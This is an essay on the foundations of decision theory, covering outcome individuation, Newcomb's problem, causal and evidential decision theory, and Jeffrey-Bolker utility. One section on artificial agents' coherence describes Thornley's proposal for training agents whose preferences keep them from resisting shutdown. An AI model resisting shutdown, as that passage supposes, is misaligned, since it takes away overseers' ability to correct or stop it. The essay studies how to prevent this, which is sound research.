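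If "home, having turned down the mountains" is an outcome, Savage needs an act that leads to it in every state. He also needs gambles that include it, such as one that gives this outcome if a coin lands heads and Rome if it lands tails. Maurice must be able to say whether he prefers this gamble to going to Rome for certain. But if these are his only options, he can't turn down the mountains, so the gamble can't lead to that outcome. Adding mountaineering to the options doesn't solve the problem, because going to Rome would then also mean turning down the mountains, and that may be a different outcome from the original trip to Rome.

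This is worse than the miserable wet stroll without rain. We can imagine someone getting soaked on a dry day, perhaps by a burst pipe, but Maurice can't have refused an offer that nobody made.

One response is to describe the outcome by something that could happen whatever the options were. Maurice could look like a coward because his friends wrongly believe that he refused to go climbing, so "home, looking like a coward" can be assigned to any act. This works if he minds looking like a coward, but if he minds actually having been one, the outcome has to include what he refused. The theory must then either exclude that outcome or drop the assumption that every function from states to outcomes is an act.

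### Momentary states and whole trajectories

The same question has divided researchers trying to predict how advanced artificial agents will behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that agents whose choices violate the axioms of expected utility do worse than they could by their own standards, and that strong enough optimisation will remove any violations that humans could predict. He concludes that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to us. Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function.

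Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, finds Shah broadly right and traces the disagreement to what counts as an outcome. The axioms apply to an agent's preferences at one time over a set of outcomes, only one of which will occur, while Yudkowsky's claim is about the behaviour we would observe from an agent over time. To apply the axioms to behaviour, we have to decide whether an outcome is the state of the world at one time, which Ngo calls a *world-state*, or a complete history, which he calls a *world-trajectory*.

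Ngo describes an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco, so it spends $150 to end up where it started. If outcomes are world-states and the agent could have stayed put each time, its preferences form the same kind of cycle as Maurice's. If outcomes are trajectories, the agent may just like round trips. No behaviour could then count as incoherent, because for any series of choices, some utility function gives the highest value to exactly those trajectories in which the agent makes those choices.

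With world-states, Ngo calls an agent coherent if we can give each state *s* a fixed value *u*(*s*) such that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, where

V(*s*) = *u*(*s*) + the expected V of the next state under the best available action

This rules out some behaviour, but also some reasonable goals. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. There may be no snapshot that shows whether you succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

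Ngo then argues that the traveller isn't incoherent even if its preferences are over world-states. The agent that returns to San Francisco is older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip, so it ends up in a new state F′ rather than the original F. If you refuse an ice cream and accept one a second later, you end up with an ice cream and a memory of having refused one, an outcome that wasn't available at your first choice. Maurice had to say that cowardice mattered to him before he could split "home", whereas these states differ whatever the agent cares about, and no axiom forbids it from caring about the differences. Ngo also notes that if the laws of physics are reversible, a complete snapshot of the world already contains all information about its past. Preferences over snapshots would then be as permissive as preferences over trajectories, but he sets this aside and considers only large-scale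 features of the world.

He concludes that calling an agent "coherent" rules out behaviour only if we group outcomes by the features that humans consider important, and he thinks the standard arguments no longer apply once we do. He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, but that he stood by the broad argument. His claim that the standard arguments no longer apply seems too strong, because the axioms apply to any set of outcomes, including a coarse one. But the axioms give no reason to think that an agent will divide up the world as we do.

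*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* makes that choice by placing value only on the final state an agent reaches. Suppose that an agent ends in A when it could have reached B, and from a different starting point ends in B when it could have reached A. Its behaviour can be optimal only if A and B have the same value. If the agent prefers one to the other, it made a mistake in at least one case. We can excuse the behaviour by supposing that the agent is indifferent between A and B, but we could excuse any behaviour by supposing that it is indifferent to everything. Coherence therefore rules out some behaviour here only if we assume that final states are what matter and that the agent isn't indifferent among too many of them.

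Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah, and defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. One reason to expect a force towards such behaviour is that people usually train agents by scoring results, and an agent scored on where it ends up and what it has left will be penalised for paying to travel in circles. This is a good reason to expect some agents to care about coarse results, but it comes from facts about training rather than from the axioms.

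In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) wants to design an agent's preferences, so he has to decide what the outcomes are. He chooses trajectories, which are sequences of alternating states and actions. Informally, he describes them as possible "lives" of the agent. His states are ways the environment could be at a time, so they differ from the states that label the columns of a decision table. To keep agents from resisting shutdown, he proposes training them to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. For example, an agent might prefer a long life with twenty paperclips to a long life with ten, but have no preference between either long life and a short life with five.

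Thornley uses "preference" to mean a pattern of choice. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This requires a standard for when an agent faces the same choice again, and Thornley's training method groups trajectories by length to provide one. The agent gets less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, and it can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before. If it could remember, it might alternate between long and short. Each choice would then be predictable from the one before, and someone who divided the options by what the agent had previously chosen could say that it had a definite preference every time.

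## Newcomb's problem and what may count as a state

People can also divide the states in a decision table in more than one way, and the answer to Newcomb's problem seems to depend on which division they use. The philosopher Robert Nozick first presented the problem in 1969. *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984) traces philosophers' interest in it to an apparent conflict between two attractive principles, dominance and the decision rule in Richard Jeffrey's theory.

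You have two boxes in front of you, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor studied you and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected you to take that box alone. Its predictions are correct for 99% of people who take one box and 99% of people who take two. Assume that you care only about money and that every dollar is worth the same to you.

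One natural table has a column for each thing the opaque box might contain.

| | Full | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column. An act *dominates* another if it has a better outcome in every state, so taking both boxes dominates taking one, however likely each state is.

Another table has a column for each way the prediction might have turned out.

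| | Prediction right (0.99) | Prediction wrong (0.01) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 11,000 |

Here neither act dominates, and taking one box is better by $979,000. Both tables contain the same four amounts of money, and both have the form Savage requires, with a definite outcome in each cell and exactly one true column.

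Jeffrey's theory doesn't require a choice between the two tables, because its formula gives the same values for both. In the table with "full" and "empty", "full" has a probability of 0.99 given that you take one box and 0.01 given that you take both, so the values are again 990,000 and 11,000. Savage's formula gives each column the same probability in every row, so anyone who uses it needs a rule about which columns are allowed.

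### When dominance gives bad advice

Savage's formula implies that you should never choose a dominated act, but the textbook chapter *Decision Theory* warns that this is sometimes very bad advice. Joyce's drinker follows this advice, as does a student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, who decides not to study for an exam, reasoning that the effort would be wasted whether he passes or fails.

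Jeffrey's example is nuclear disarmament. Suppose a country would be slightly better off without its weapons, both in war and in peace.

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapons | −10 | 0 |
| Disarm | −9 | 1 |

Disarming dominates keeping the weapons. But the weapons might deter an attack, so that the probability of war is 0.1 if the country keeps them and 0.5 if it disarms. Keeping them then has an expected value of −1, and disarming has an expected value of −4.

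The usual remedy is to require that the states not depend on the act. Charlow (2022), in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, thinks this requirement has a logical motivation. The argument for disarming looks valid: disarming is better if there is war and better if there is peace, and there will be one or the other. Charlow denies that accepting the premises of such a spurious argument commits anyone to its conclusion. He suggests that this is a reason to admit only "well-formed" decision problems, as theories like Savage's do, but we still have to say which problems are well formed.

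States can be causally or evidentially independent of acts. The states in the student's table are neither, since studying causes passing and is also evidence of it. In a talk on the probabilities of acts, Joyce points out that acts typically indicate outcomes only to the extent that they promote or inhibit them, so it often makes no difference which kind of independence we require.

In Newcomb's problem, the states "full" and "empty" pass only the causal test, while "prediction right" and "prediction wrong" pass only the evidential test. The prediction has a 0.99 probability of being right whichever act you choose, so your act is no evidence about its accuracy. But your act does influence its accuracy, because if the box is full, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong. The causal test therefore allows only the table that favours taking both boxes, and the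 evidential test allows only the table that favours taking one box.

*Timeless Decision Theory* states the dominance principle with the causal test built in, so it applies only when your choice can't causally affect the state. It also mentions the embarrassing result that people who follow the evidential test end up with the money. Defenders of the causal test answer that the predictor rewards irrational people. They can add that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would want you to take both, whatever she saw. This is a strong argument about what you should do once the boxes are in front of you. People who take one box can reply that they don't have the friend's information, and that among people who choose without it, those who take one box almost always do better.

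### States that the agent cannot affect

Anyone who accepts the causal test needs a way to find suitable states in other problems. David Lewis proposed using *dependency hypotheses*. According to *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, he defined these as claims that settle, in full detail, which of the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now, and how. With dependency hypotheses as the states, the disarmament table needs different columns.

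| | War either way (0.1) | War only if disarmed (0.4) | Peace either way (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapons | −10 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Disarm | −9 | −9 | 1 | −4 |

There could be a fourth column, "war only if armed", but we can give it a probability of zero. The country can affect whether there is a war, but it can't affect whether war *depends* on disarming. Each column can therefore have one probability for both rows, as Savage's formula requires, and disarming no longer dominates. Joyce writes the formula as

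U(A) = P(K₁) × *u*(A, K₁) + P(K₂) × *u*(A, K₂) + …

where K₁, K₂ and so on are the dependency hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem, Lewis gives credence only to "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do", so he takes both boxes.

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start with a question people ask about any major decision: what would happen if I did this? They call an answer of the form "if I were to do *a*, then *c* would happen" a *counterfactual*. *An argument against some causal decision theories* gives their formula, which in words is

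U(A) = P(if I did A, S₁ would hold) × *u*(A and S₁) + P(if I did A, S₂ would hold) × *u*(A and S₂) + …

This lets us use the columns "war" and "peace" after all. The probability that there would be war if the country disarmed is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so the values are again −1 and −4. In Newcomb's problem, if the box is full with probability *p*, then the probability that it would be full if you took one box is also *p*, and the same is true if you took both. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p*, and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000.

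This result depends on how we read the counterfactuals. You might say, "If I took only one box, the predictor would have expected that, so the box would be full." This reading is called *backtracking* because it goes from an act back to its causes. Such readings are common in ordinary English. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep. We can truly say that if he had got up at six rather than eight, he would have gone to bed at ten rather than midnight. The paper allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate that their counterfactuals don't backtrack, but this only clarifies what their formula calculates. It doesn't show that we should choose by that formula instead of one that allows backtracking.

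The two approaches can also differ about chance. If you leave a coin in your pocket, there may be no fact about how it would have landed if you had tossed it. Gibbard and Harper's formula would then lack the counterfactual it needs, but a dependency hypothesis could still specify that the coin would have had a 50% chance of landing heads. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* notes that theories differ on exactly what these act-independent states are.

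### States built from acts and outcomes

For Lewis and for Gibbard and Harper, the important facts are about what each act would lead to. In *States of Nature and the Nature of States*, Karni (2016) discusses an approach in which such facts define a state, so that each state is a function from acts to outcomes. He and Vierø used this approach for agents who discover new possibilities.

Newcomb's problem has two acts and four outcomes, so there are 4² = 16 functions from acts to outcomes. Twelve of them assign an act an amount it can't produce, such as $1,000 for taking only the opaque box, which leaves four states.

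| State | If you take the opaque box | If you take both | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | full whatever you do |
| s₂ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | prediction right whatever you do |
| s₃ | 0 | 1,001,000 | prediction wrong whatever you do |
| s₄ | 0 | 1,000 | empty whatever you do |

Both of the original tables are now part of one larger table. If we keep only s₁ and s₄, we get the table with "full" and "empty", and if we keep only s₂ and s₃, we get the table about the prediction. With all four states, neither act dominates. The expected values are

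- one box: 1,000,000 × (P(s₁) + P(s₂))
- both boxes: 1,000,000 × (P(s₁) + P(s₃)) + 1,000

so taking one box is better exactly when P(s₂) − P(s₃) is greater than 0.001. The disagreement about columns has become a disagreement about probabilities. A causal decision theorist gives s₂ and s₃ a probability of zero, because in those states the contents of a closed box depend on what you do today.

The predictor's record may seem able to settle which probabilities are correct. People who take one box find the million 99% of the time, and people who take both find it 1% of the time. If your act is no evidence about which of the four states is true, then P(s₁) + P(s₂) = 0.99 and P(s₁) + P(s₃) = 0.01. Subtracting gives P(s₂) − P(s₃) = 0.98, so you should take one box.

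A causal decision theorist can explain the same record without s₂ and s₃, by saying that people who take one box are nearly always in s₁ and people who take both are nearly always in s₄. Your act is then evidence about the state, so we can't use the subtraction. The construction lists every way that outcomes might depend on acts, but it doesn't guarantee that these states are evidentially independent of the act. We still have to decide whether states need to be independent in this sense.

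The construction also leads to a regress. Savage's proof needs an act for every assignment of outcomes to states. Four states and four outcomes give 4⁴ = 256 such acts, including one that pays $1,001,000 in s₂ and nothing otherwise. But if a state must specify the outcome of *every* act, it must cover all 256 acts instead of the original two. That allows up to 4²⁵⁶ states, a number with 155 digits. These new states allow still more acts, which need still more states, and so on.

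We can stop the regress after one round by treating the additional acts as bets on the original four states. The original state already determines what each bet pays, so the bets add no new uncertainty. This works mathematically, but nobody could settle some of the bets, such as a bet on s₂. If you take only the opaque box and find the million, both s₁ and s₂ fit what you saw, and telling them apart would require knowing what you would have found if you had taken both boxes. This is awkward for a theory that derives probabilities from preferences about such bets, because s₁ and s₂ are the states that the two sides disagree about.

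### Whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts

If the causal decision theorist is right about s₂ and s₃, the probability that the box is full depends on how likely you are to take it alone. Call that probability *q*. Then

P(full) = 0.99*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*) = 0.01 + 0.98*q*

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that a rational person can have a probability like *q* while deciding what to do. Hájek examines and rejects their arguments in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. His usual example is someone choosing between red and white wine.

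Spohn argued in 1977 that probabilities for acts play no role in making decisions. You choose the act you like most, however probable it was that you would choose it. How much you like an act depends on what you think it would lead to and how much you would like that. In Savage's omelette example, the calculation doesn't include the probability that you will break the egg into the bowl.

Hájek replies that causal decision theory seems to need such probabilities when a person's acts are correlated with the dependency hypotheses. Newcomb's problem shows this only partly, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is. But suppose you could also take a cheque for $600,000 instead of either box, and the predictor is still 99% accurate about whether you will take the opaque box alone. If *q* is 0.9, taking both boxes has a causal expected value of $893,000, which is more than the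 cheque. If *q* is 0.5, it is worth $501,000, which is less. A causal decision theorist can't choose between both boxes and the cheque without a value for *q*.

The value of *q* may also change as you deliberate. Hájek describes a model by Brian Skyrms in which people calculate the expected utility of each option from their current probabilities, raise the probabilities of the options that do better than the status quo, and repeat. Someone who starts with *q* at 0.9 will shift from taking one box towards taking both. This lowers *q*, and once it is below about 0.6, the cheque is worth more than both boxes, so they end up taking the cheque. In this model, deliberation consists largely of revising the probabilities that Spohn and Levi think deliberation rules out.

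Spohn also argues that the bets you would accept on your own choices don't reveal how probable you think those choices are. Many philosophers measure how probable you think something is by the odds at which you would bet on it. Suppose you like red wine $2 more than white, and I offer you a bet that you will choose white. If the bet costs $1 and pays $4, you will accept it, order the white and gain $3. You will do the same if it costs $100 and pays $103, because you care only about the gain, even though the odds are completely different. Levi argues similarly that the fair odds for your own options collapse to 0 and 1.

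Both arguments assume that your probability for something just is the odds you would consider fair. Hájek rejects this because a bet can affect the event being bet on. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if someone offered him a million dollars for doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying about it. This seems right, but it shows only that bets on your own acts are a poor way to measure *q*, not that *q* doesn't exist.

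Levi's best-known argument is that if you assign probabilities to your own options, principles of choice can never rule out any available option. These principles divide your available options into those you may rationally choose and those you may not. Levi argues that if you assign these probabilities, you must be certain that you will choose rationally, so you would regard only the rational options as possible. But an option counts as available only if you regard it as possible, so every available option would be rational.

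Hájek gives several replies.

- You don't have to be certain that you will be rational, and your evidence about yourself probably doesn't justify such certainty.
- Even if you are certain that you will choose rationally, you may not yet have worked out *which* choice that is.
- An option is available if you are able to choose it, and you can be able to order white wine while being sure that you will order red.

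The point about working things out seems especially important for embedded agents, which often can't tell what follows from facts they already know. But Levi has identified a real problem. Demski and Garrabrant's agent, for example, couldn't evaluate taking the five-dollar bill because it was certain it would take the ten. Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. The calculation then need not fail, but his approach doesn't determine what the conditional probability should be.

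The philosopher Huw Price claims that from your own point of view, you have no evidence about what you will choose. Joyce, in Hájek's account, thinks you have better evidence than anyone else, because your own decision generates it and overrides whatever observers know about your habits. Wlodek Rabinowicz argued in 2002 that nobody had made a compelling case against assigning probabilities to one's own acts, and that the issue matters less to theories of rational choice and games than some claim. Levi disagrees with him on both points in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

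If you deny that you have probabilities for your own choices, you must also deny that you have probabilities for some other things. Hájek imagines a twin who faces the same decision and who you believe will choose whatever you choose. If you can't have a probability for your own choice, you can't have one for your twin's either. In Newcomb's problem, given the predictor's record, any definite value for P(full) fixes *q*, so anyone who refuses to assign *q* must also refuse to assign a probability to the box containing a million dollars.

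A weaker claim might survive these objections. Vavova, commenting on Hájek, describes the view as the claim that it isn't rational to take predictions of your own choice *into account* while deliberating. You could have such a prediction and still not use it. For example, if you wanted white wine tonight, it would be odd to order red because you usually do. But in the cheque example, a causal decision theorist uses *q* as evidence about what is in the box, and it is hard to see why they shouldn't.

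Spohn's argument therefore works best when the states have nothing to do with the agent. If the world contains a good prediction of what the agent will do, the agent's beliefs about the world and about its choice constrain each other, and it can't simply leave its act out of those beliefs.

### A predictor in the same world as the agent

So far we have made assumptions only about the predictor's record. Suppose it achieves this record by examining the agent's brain or program. Let F be the facts about how the agent worked yesterday.

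- F led to the prediction, which determined what is in the box.
- F also leads to the agent's choice today.

Neither the choice nor the contents causes the other, but both depend on the same facts. If the agent is deterministic and nothing unforeseen disturbs it, a state that includes all of F and everything else that affects the agent already fixes what the agent will do. Such a state can't be a column in a table with two rows, for the same reason that a complete history can't. The states "full" and "empty" are coarse enough to leave both acts open, but they are still evidence about F.

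*Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a case where the causal test allows a column that is too informative. Billy has written a proposition P on a slip of paper and offers Suzie a choice of two bets.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the past was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2. Nothing she does now can affect the past, so P passes the causal test, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false. But if her choices have deterministic causes, P is true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1, so she is certain to lose $1 with Bet 1 and win $1 with Bet 2. The paper concludes that causal decision theory gives plainly wrong advice here because it considers an act's effects but not its causes.

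A causal decision theorist could reply that P is not a legitimate state, because one of the two acts is impossible in each column. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* also separates legitimate from illegitimate ways of specifying certain decision problems. This reply seems reasonable, but it requires a state to leave every act open as well as be causally independent of the acts. The agent therefore can't use everything outside its influence as the state.

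It is then hard to say whether "full" should be allowed as a state. If the predictor were right every time, nobody would ever take both boxes and find the million, so the $1,001,000 outcome would never occur, just as Suzie never wins $10. Someone who takes both boxes when the predictor is 99% accurate has to decide whether to keep doing so as its accuracy approaches 100%. If they always would, they need to explain why Suzie's case is different. They could say that the predictor's success depends on how it works and that it could have failed, whereas P contradicts Bet 1 by definition. This is a real difference, but if the agent is certain that the predictor won't fail, it isn't obvious why the difference should matter to its choice.

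An embedded predictor also has limits. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that a free agent's choice can't always be predicted, even by someone with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. Prediction could fail this way if the agent learns what was predicted. Suppose both boxes are clear, and a stubborn agent takes both if it sees the million and only the box that is usually opaque if it doesn't. If the predictor puts the million in, the agent takes both, and if the predictor leaves it out, the agent takes one. Either way, the prediction is wrong. Hiding the contents prevents the agent from basing its choice on them.

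Another response is that the agent does control what is in the box. If the predictor ran a copy of the agent's decision procedure, we could write the problem as one program in which that procedure appears twice, and the agent could regard itself as choosing the result in both places. It would then take one box. But the copy ran yesterday, so today's choice does not cause its result, and "control" must mean something other than causal influence.

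## A button that may never be pressed, and preferences without worlds

However we choose the columns of a decision table, we still need outcomes to put in its cells. If we keep adding detail to an outcome, it becomes a whole world, or complete history. An agent inside the world might be unable to evaluate one even if given the full description.

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) describes a button that you can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, however long you wait, and never pressing it is worth −10. You lose nothing by waiting until tomorrow, but if you do that every day, you end up with −10. The example comes from the *procrastination paradox*, a puzzle about how an agent can know whether it will eventually act.

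Suppose we describe each world by a string of digits, with a 0 for each day before you press the button and a 1 for the day you press it. A utility function is *computable* if some program can read such a description, print the world's utility to within any margin of error we choose, and stop. For the button, the obvious program reads along the string and prints 10 when it finds a 1. In the world 0000000…, where you never press the button, it searches forever.

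No program can compute the utility of every world, even to within 1. Suppose one could. Given the world with only zeros, it would have to print a number close to −10 and stop after reading only finitely many digits, say the first thousand. Given a world where you first press the button on day 1,001, it would read the same thousand zeros and print the same number, but the correct answer is 10.

The same argument shows that if a utility function is computable, worlds that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. We could satisfy this condition by making the button worth less the later it is pressed. For example, if pressing it after *n* days is worth 20 × 0.99ⁿ − 10, a program that has read 757 zeros can print −10 and be within 0.01 of the true utility, whatever comes next. But this is a different preference, because it makes pressing the button very late almost as bad as never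 pressing it.

### Evaluating whole worlds with a program

Demski uses the button to argue against a view he calls *reductive utility*, which has three parts.

- Each world is a possible physical configuration of the universe, and a rational agent's beliefs are about which of these worlds is actual.
- A utility function that gives each world a number represents the agent's preferences.
- This function is computable.

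If an agent chooses by searching for worlds with high utility, it seems to need a way to calculate their utility. People who think of brains as computers may also find it hard to see how a brain could have values that no computer can calculate. Demski worried that he was attacking a straw man, but he says another researcher's similar remarks prompted the essay. Ben Pace, who reviewed it, wrote that he had held the view himself.

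If worlds are arrangements of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the view requires the utility function to include a way of detecting beauty in them. The view also leaves no room for uncertainty about value once all the facts about the world are known.

Demski grants that a defender of reductive utility might count the button example in the view's favor, since the view excludes the preference that causes the paradox. He later said that he had tied computability to the rest of the view to make several points at once, and that this set up a false dichotomy. The function "10 if you ever press the button, −10 if you don't" is a valid function on worlds, and it is a problem only if utility must also be computable. One could therefore keep the worlds and drop that requirement, but the utility function would then no longer explain how the agent evaluates its options, which was a large part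 of its appeal.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's framework

Demski's alternative starts from the things an agent can think about instead of from the universe. It uses Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. Bradley (2015) explains in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that for Jeffrey, the difference between states and outcomes depends on who is deciding. Rain is a state for a farmer, but an outcome for a shaman who dances to bring it. Jeffrey therefore treats both states and outcomes as propositions, each with a probability and a desirability. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will.

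Broome (1990) sets out the mathematics in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. The propositions form a *Boolean algebra*, which means if A and B belong to it, so do "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". Bolker's theorem requires the algebra to have two further properties.

- It is *complete*, so it includes the proposition that at least one of any set of mutually exclusive propositions is true, even if the set is infinite. If it includes "first pressed on day 1", "first pressed on day 2" and so on, it also includes "pressed on some day".
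- It is *atomless*, so we can always divide a proposition into more specific ones, unless it is a contradiction. No proposition settles everything.

Broome takes his example from Savage, who used "I have a refreshing swim with friends" as an outcome. Its value depends on whether I get cramp, and the value of swimming and getting cramp depends on whether I drown. The first division might look like this, with invented numbers.

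| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | Probability × desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swim with cramp | 0.04 | −5 | −0.2 |
| Swim without cramp | 0.36 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Swim | 0.40 | 4 | 1.6 |

The probabilities of the two parts add up to the probability of the whole, and so do the products in the last column. The desirabilities don't add up. To find the desirability of the swim, we divide the sum of the products by the sum of the probabilities, which gives 1.6 / 0.4 = 4. In general,

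des(A) = *v*(A) / P(A)

where *v*(A) is the number in the last column. Mathematicians call an assignment that adds up in this way a *measure*, and they call *v* a *signed* measure because it can be negative. If A and B can't both be true, this definition gives Jeffrey's formula in another form:

des(A or B) = (P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

The −5 for swimming with cramp is also an average. It could come from a 0.01 chance of drowning, with a desirability of −599, and a 0.99 chance of surviving, with a desirability of 1. Because the algebra is atomless, we can keep dividing propositions this way forever. As Broome points out, no proposition has a value that is independent of the agent's beliefs, so no proposition is a final outcome.

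Bolker starts with an agent's ranking of all propositions except the contradiction, instead of assuming these numbers. He proves that suitable numbers exist if the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies three more axioms.

*Averaging* applies to two propositions, A and B, that can't both be true. If you prefer A to B, you must rank "A or B" between them. If you are indifferent between A and B, you must also be indifferent between each of them and "A or B".

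*Impartiality* lets us compare probabilities. Suppose A and B both have a desirability of 0, and C has a desirability of 10 and a probability of 0.2. If A also has a probability of 0.2, "A or C" is worth 5. If B has a probability of 0.3, "B or C" is worth only 4, because B is more probable than A and so lowers the average further. You would be indifferent between the two combinations only if A and B were equally probable. The axiom requires this test to give the same answer whichever third proposition we use, as long as that proposition is incompatible with both A and B and isn't exactly as good as they are. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that we need expected utility theory to explain an axiom that is meant to support it, but notes that one of Savage's postulates has the same fault.

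*Continuity* prevents the ranking from jumping in the limit. The propositions "no press in the first ten days", "no press in the first hundred days" and so on approach "never pressed". If you prefer some proposition to "never pressed", you must also prefer it to "no press in the first *n* days" once *n* is large enough.

Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, explains what each axiom contributes. Averaging and continuity are enough to give each proposition a number that matches the ranking, but impartiality is needed to ensure that this number is a value divided by a probability.

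Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, and probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on to first pressing it on days 1, 2, 3 and so on. These numbers are again invented.

| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Each row takes one short calculation, although no program can compute the utility of every world. The desirabilities approach −10, as continuity requires. The agent only has to keep its estimates up to date, so it never has to find out whether it will press the button. Pressing the button today is worth 10, which is more than any value in the table, so this agent presses it immediately. The example shows only that an agent can revise its expectations consistently when the corresponding utility function is not computable.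 Demski says it doesn't solve the logical difficulties behind the procrastination paradox. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

### Richness and austerity

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) give a different argument for the framework in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*. They think a theory for agents that are part of the physical world should satisfy two conditions. *Richness* requires the theory to represent every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about the agent. *Austerity* requires it to leave out whatever the agent considers impossible.

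Savage's theory isn't rich, because it gives no probability to propositions such as "I will pick up the pen". It also isn't austere, because its proof requires the agent to have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, which Broome named the *rectangular field assumption*. One such function assigns nuclear war to states where it rains and an alien attack to states where it doesn't.

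Describing outcomes more fully gives the agent more of these impossible acts to rank. Bradley finds a similar conflict among Savage's other requirements. The outcome of each act is easiest to specify definitely when outcomes are described coarsely, but they have to be described in detail for their value not to depend on the state.

These are objections to Savage's proof more than to the idea of a decision table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report that a similar result is possible without the rectangular field assumption if one adds some structure to the set of options. They also report that Gaifman and Liu (2018) obtained essentially Savage's result with only two constant acts, where Savage needs one for every outcome. A revised version of Savage's theory could therefore assume much less than the original, although it might still leave out propositions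 about the agent's own choices.

In Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, "I will pick up the pen" is a proposition like any other. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the framework is rich. It can include propositions about the agent, but the agent may not be able to have sensible beliefs about all of them. Let X be the proposition "my probability for X is below 0.5", and suppose the agent always knows its own probabilities. If its probability for X is below 0.5, it knows X is true and should raise the probability to 1. If the probability is 0.5 or more, it knows X is false and should lower it to 0. The algebra can contain X, but no axiom connects X to the agent's actual probability for it. Any theory that gives agents perfect knowledge of their own probabilities has this problem, so it is not a reason to prefer Savage's theory.

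In this framework, the agent ranks only propositions, and the axioms exclude any proposition with probability zero from the ranking. Suppose you preferred A to B, and B had probability zero. "A or B" would then be exactly as good as A, but the averaging axiom requires it to be worse than A. Maurice therefore never has to consider a gamble in which he refuses a trip to the mountains that nobody offered him.

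But austerity can exclude too much. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is certain that it will take the ten-dollar bill, so "I take the five" is not among the propositions it ranks. It no longer has to evaluate 0/0, but it also has no way to explain why ten dollars is better than five. To compare the two bills, it has to give nonzero probability to taking each, which some philosophers think a deliberating agent can't do. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* accepts that austerity limits the use of counterfactuals, but claims we can reconstruct many of the useful ones within the framework.

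### What the framework does not say about control

Jeffrey defines acts as propositions that the agent can make true, but nothing in the algebra identifies which propositions these are. "I press the button" and "the sun shines tomorrow" might have the same probability and desirability, yet the agent can make only the first true, and we have to add that information separately. *Coherent Care*, a later essay by Demski, adds it by pairing the agent's beliefs and values with a set of available actions. Herrmann thinks that representing how an agent comes to see itself as having control over something will take more than people usually do in this framework. He and his colleagues don't claim that the framework solves every problem of embedded agency.

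They also distinguish a framework, which represents beliefs and preferences, from a rule for choosing. Jeffrey's rule is to choose the act with the highest desirability, but one can combine the framework with causal decision theory instead. Joyce (1999) generalised Bolker's theorem and proved a similar one for causal decision theory, using the probability of a state on the supposition that the agent performs a given act.

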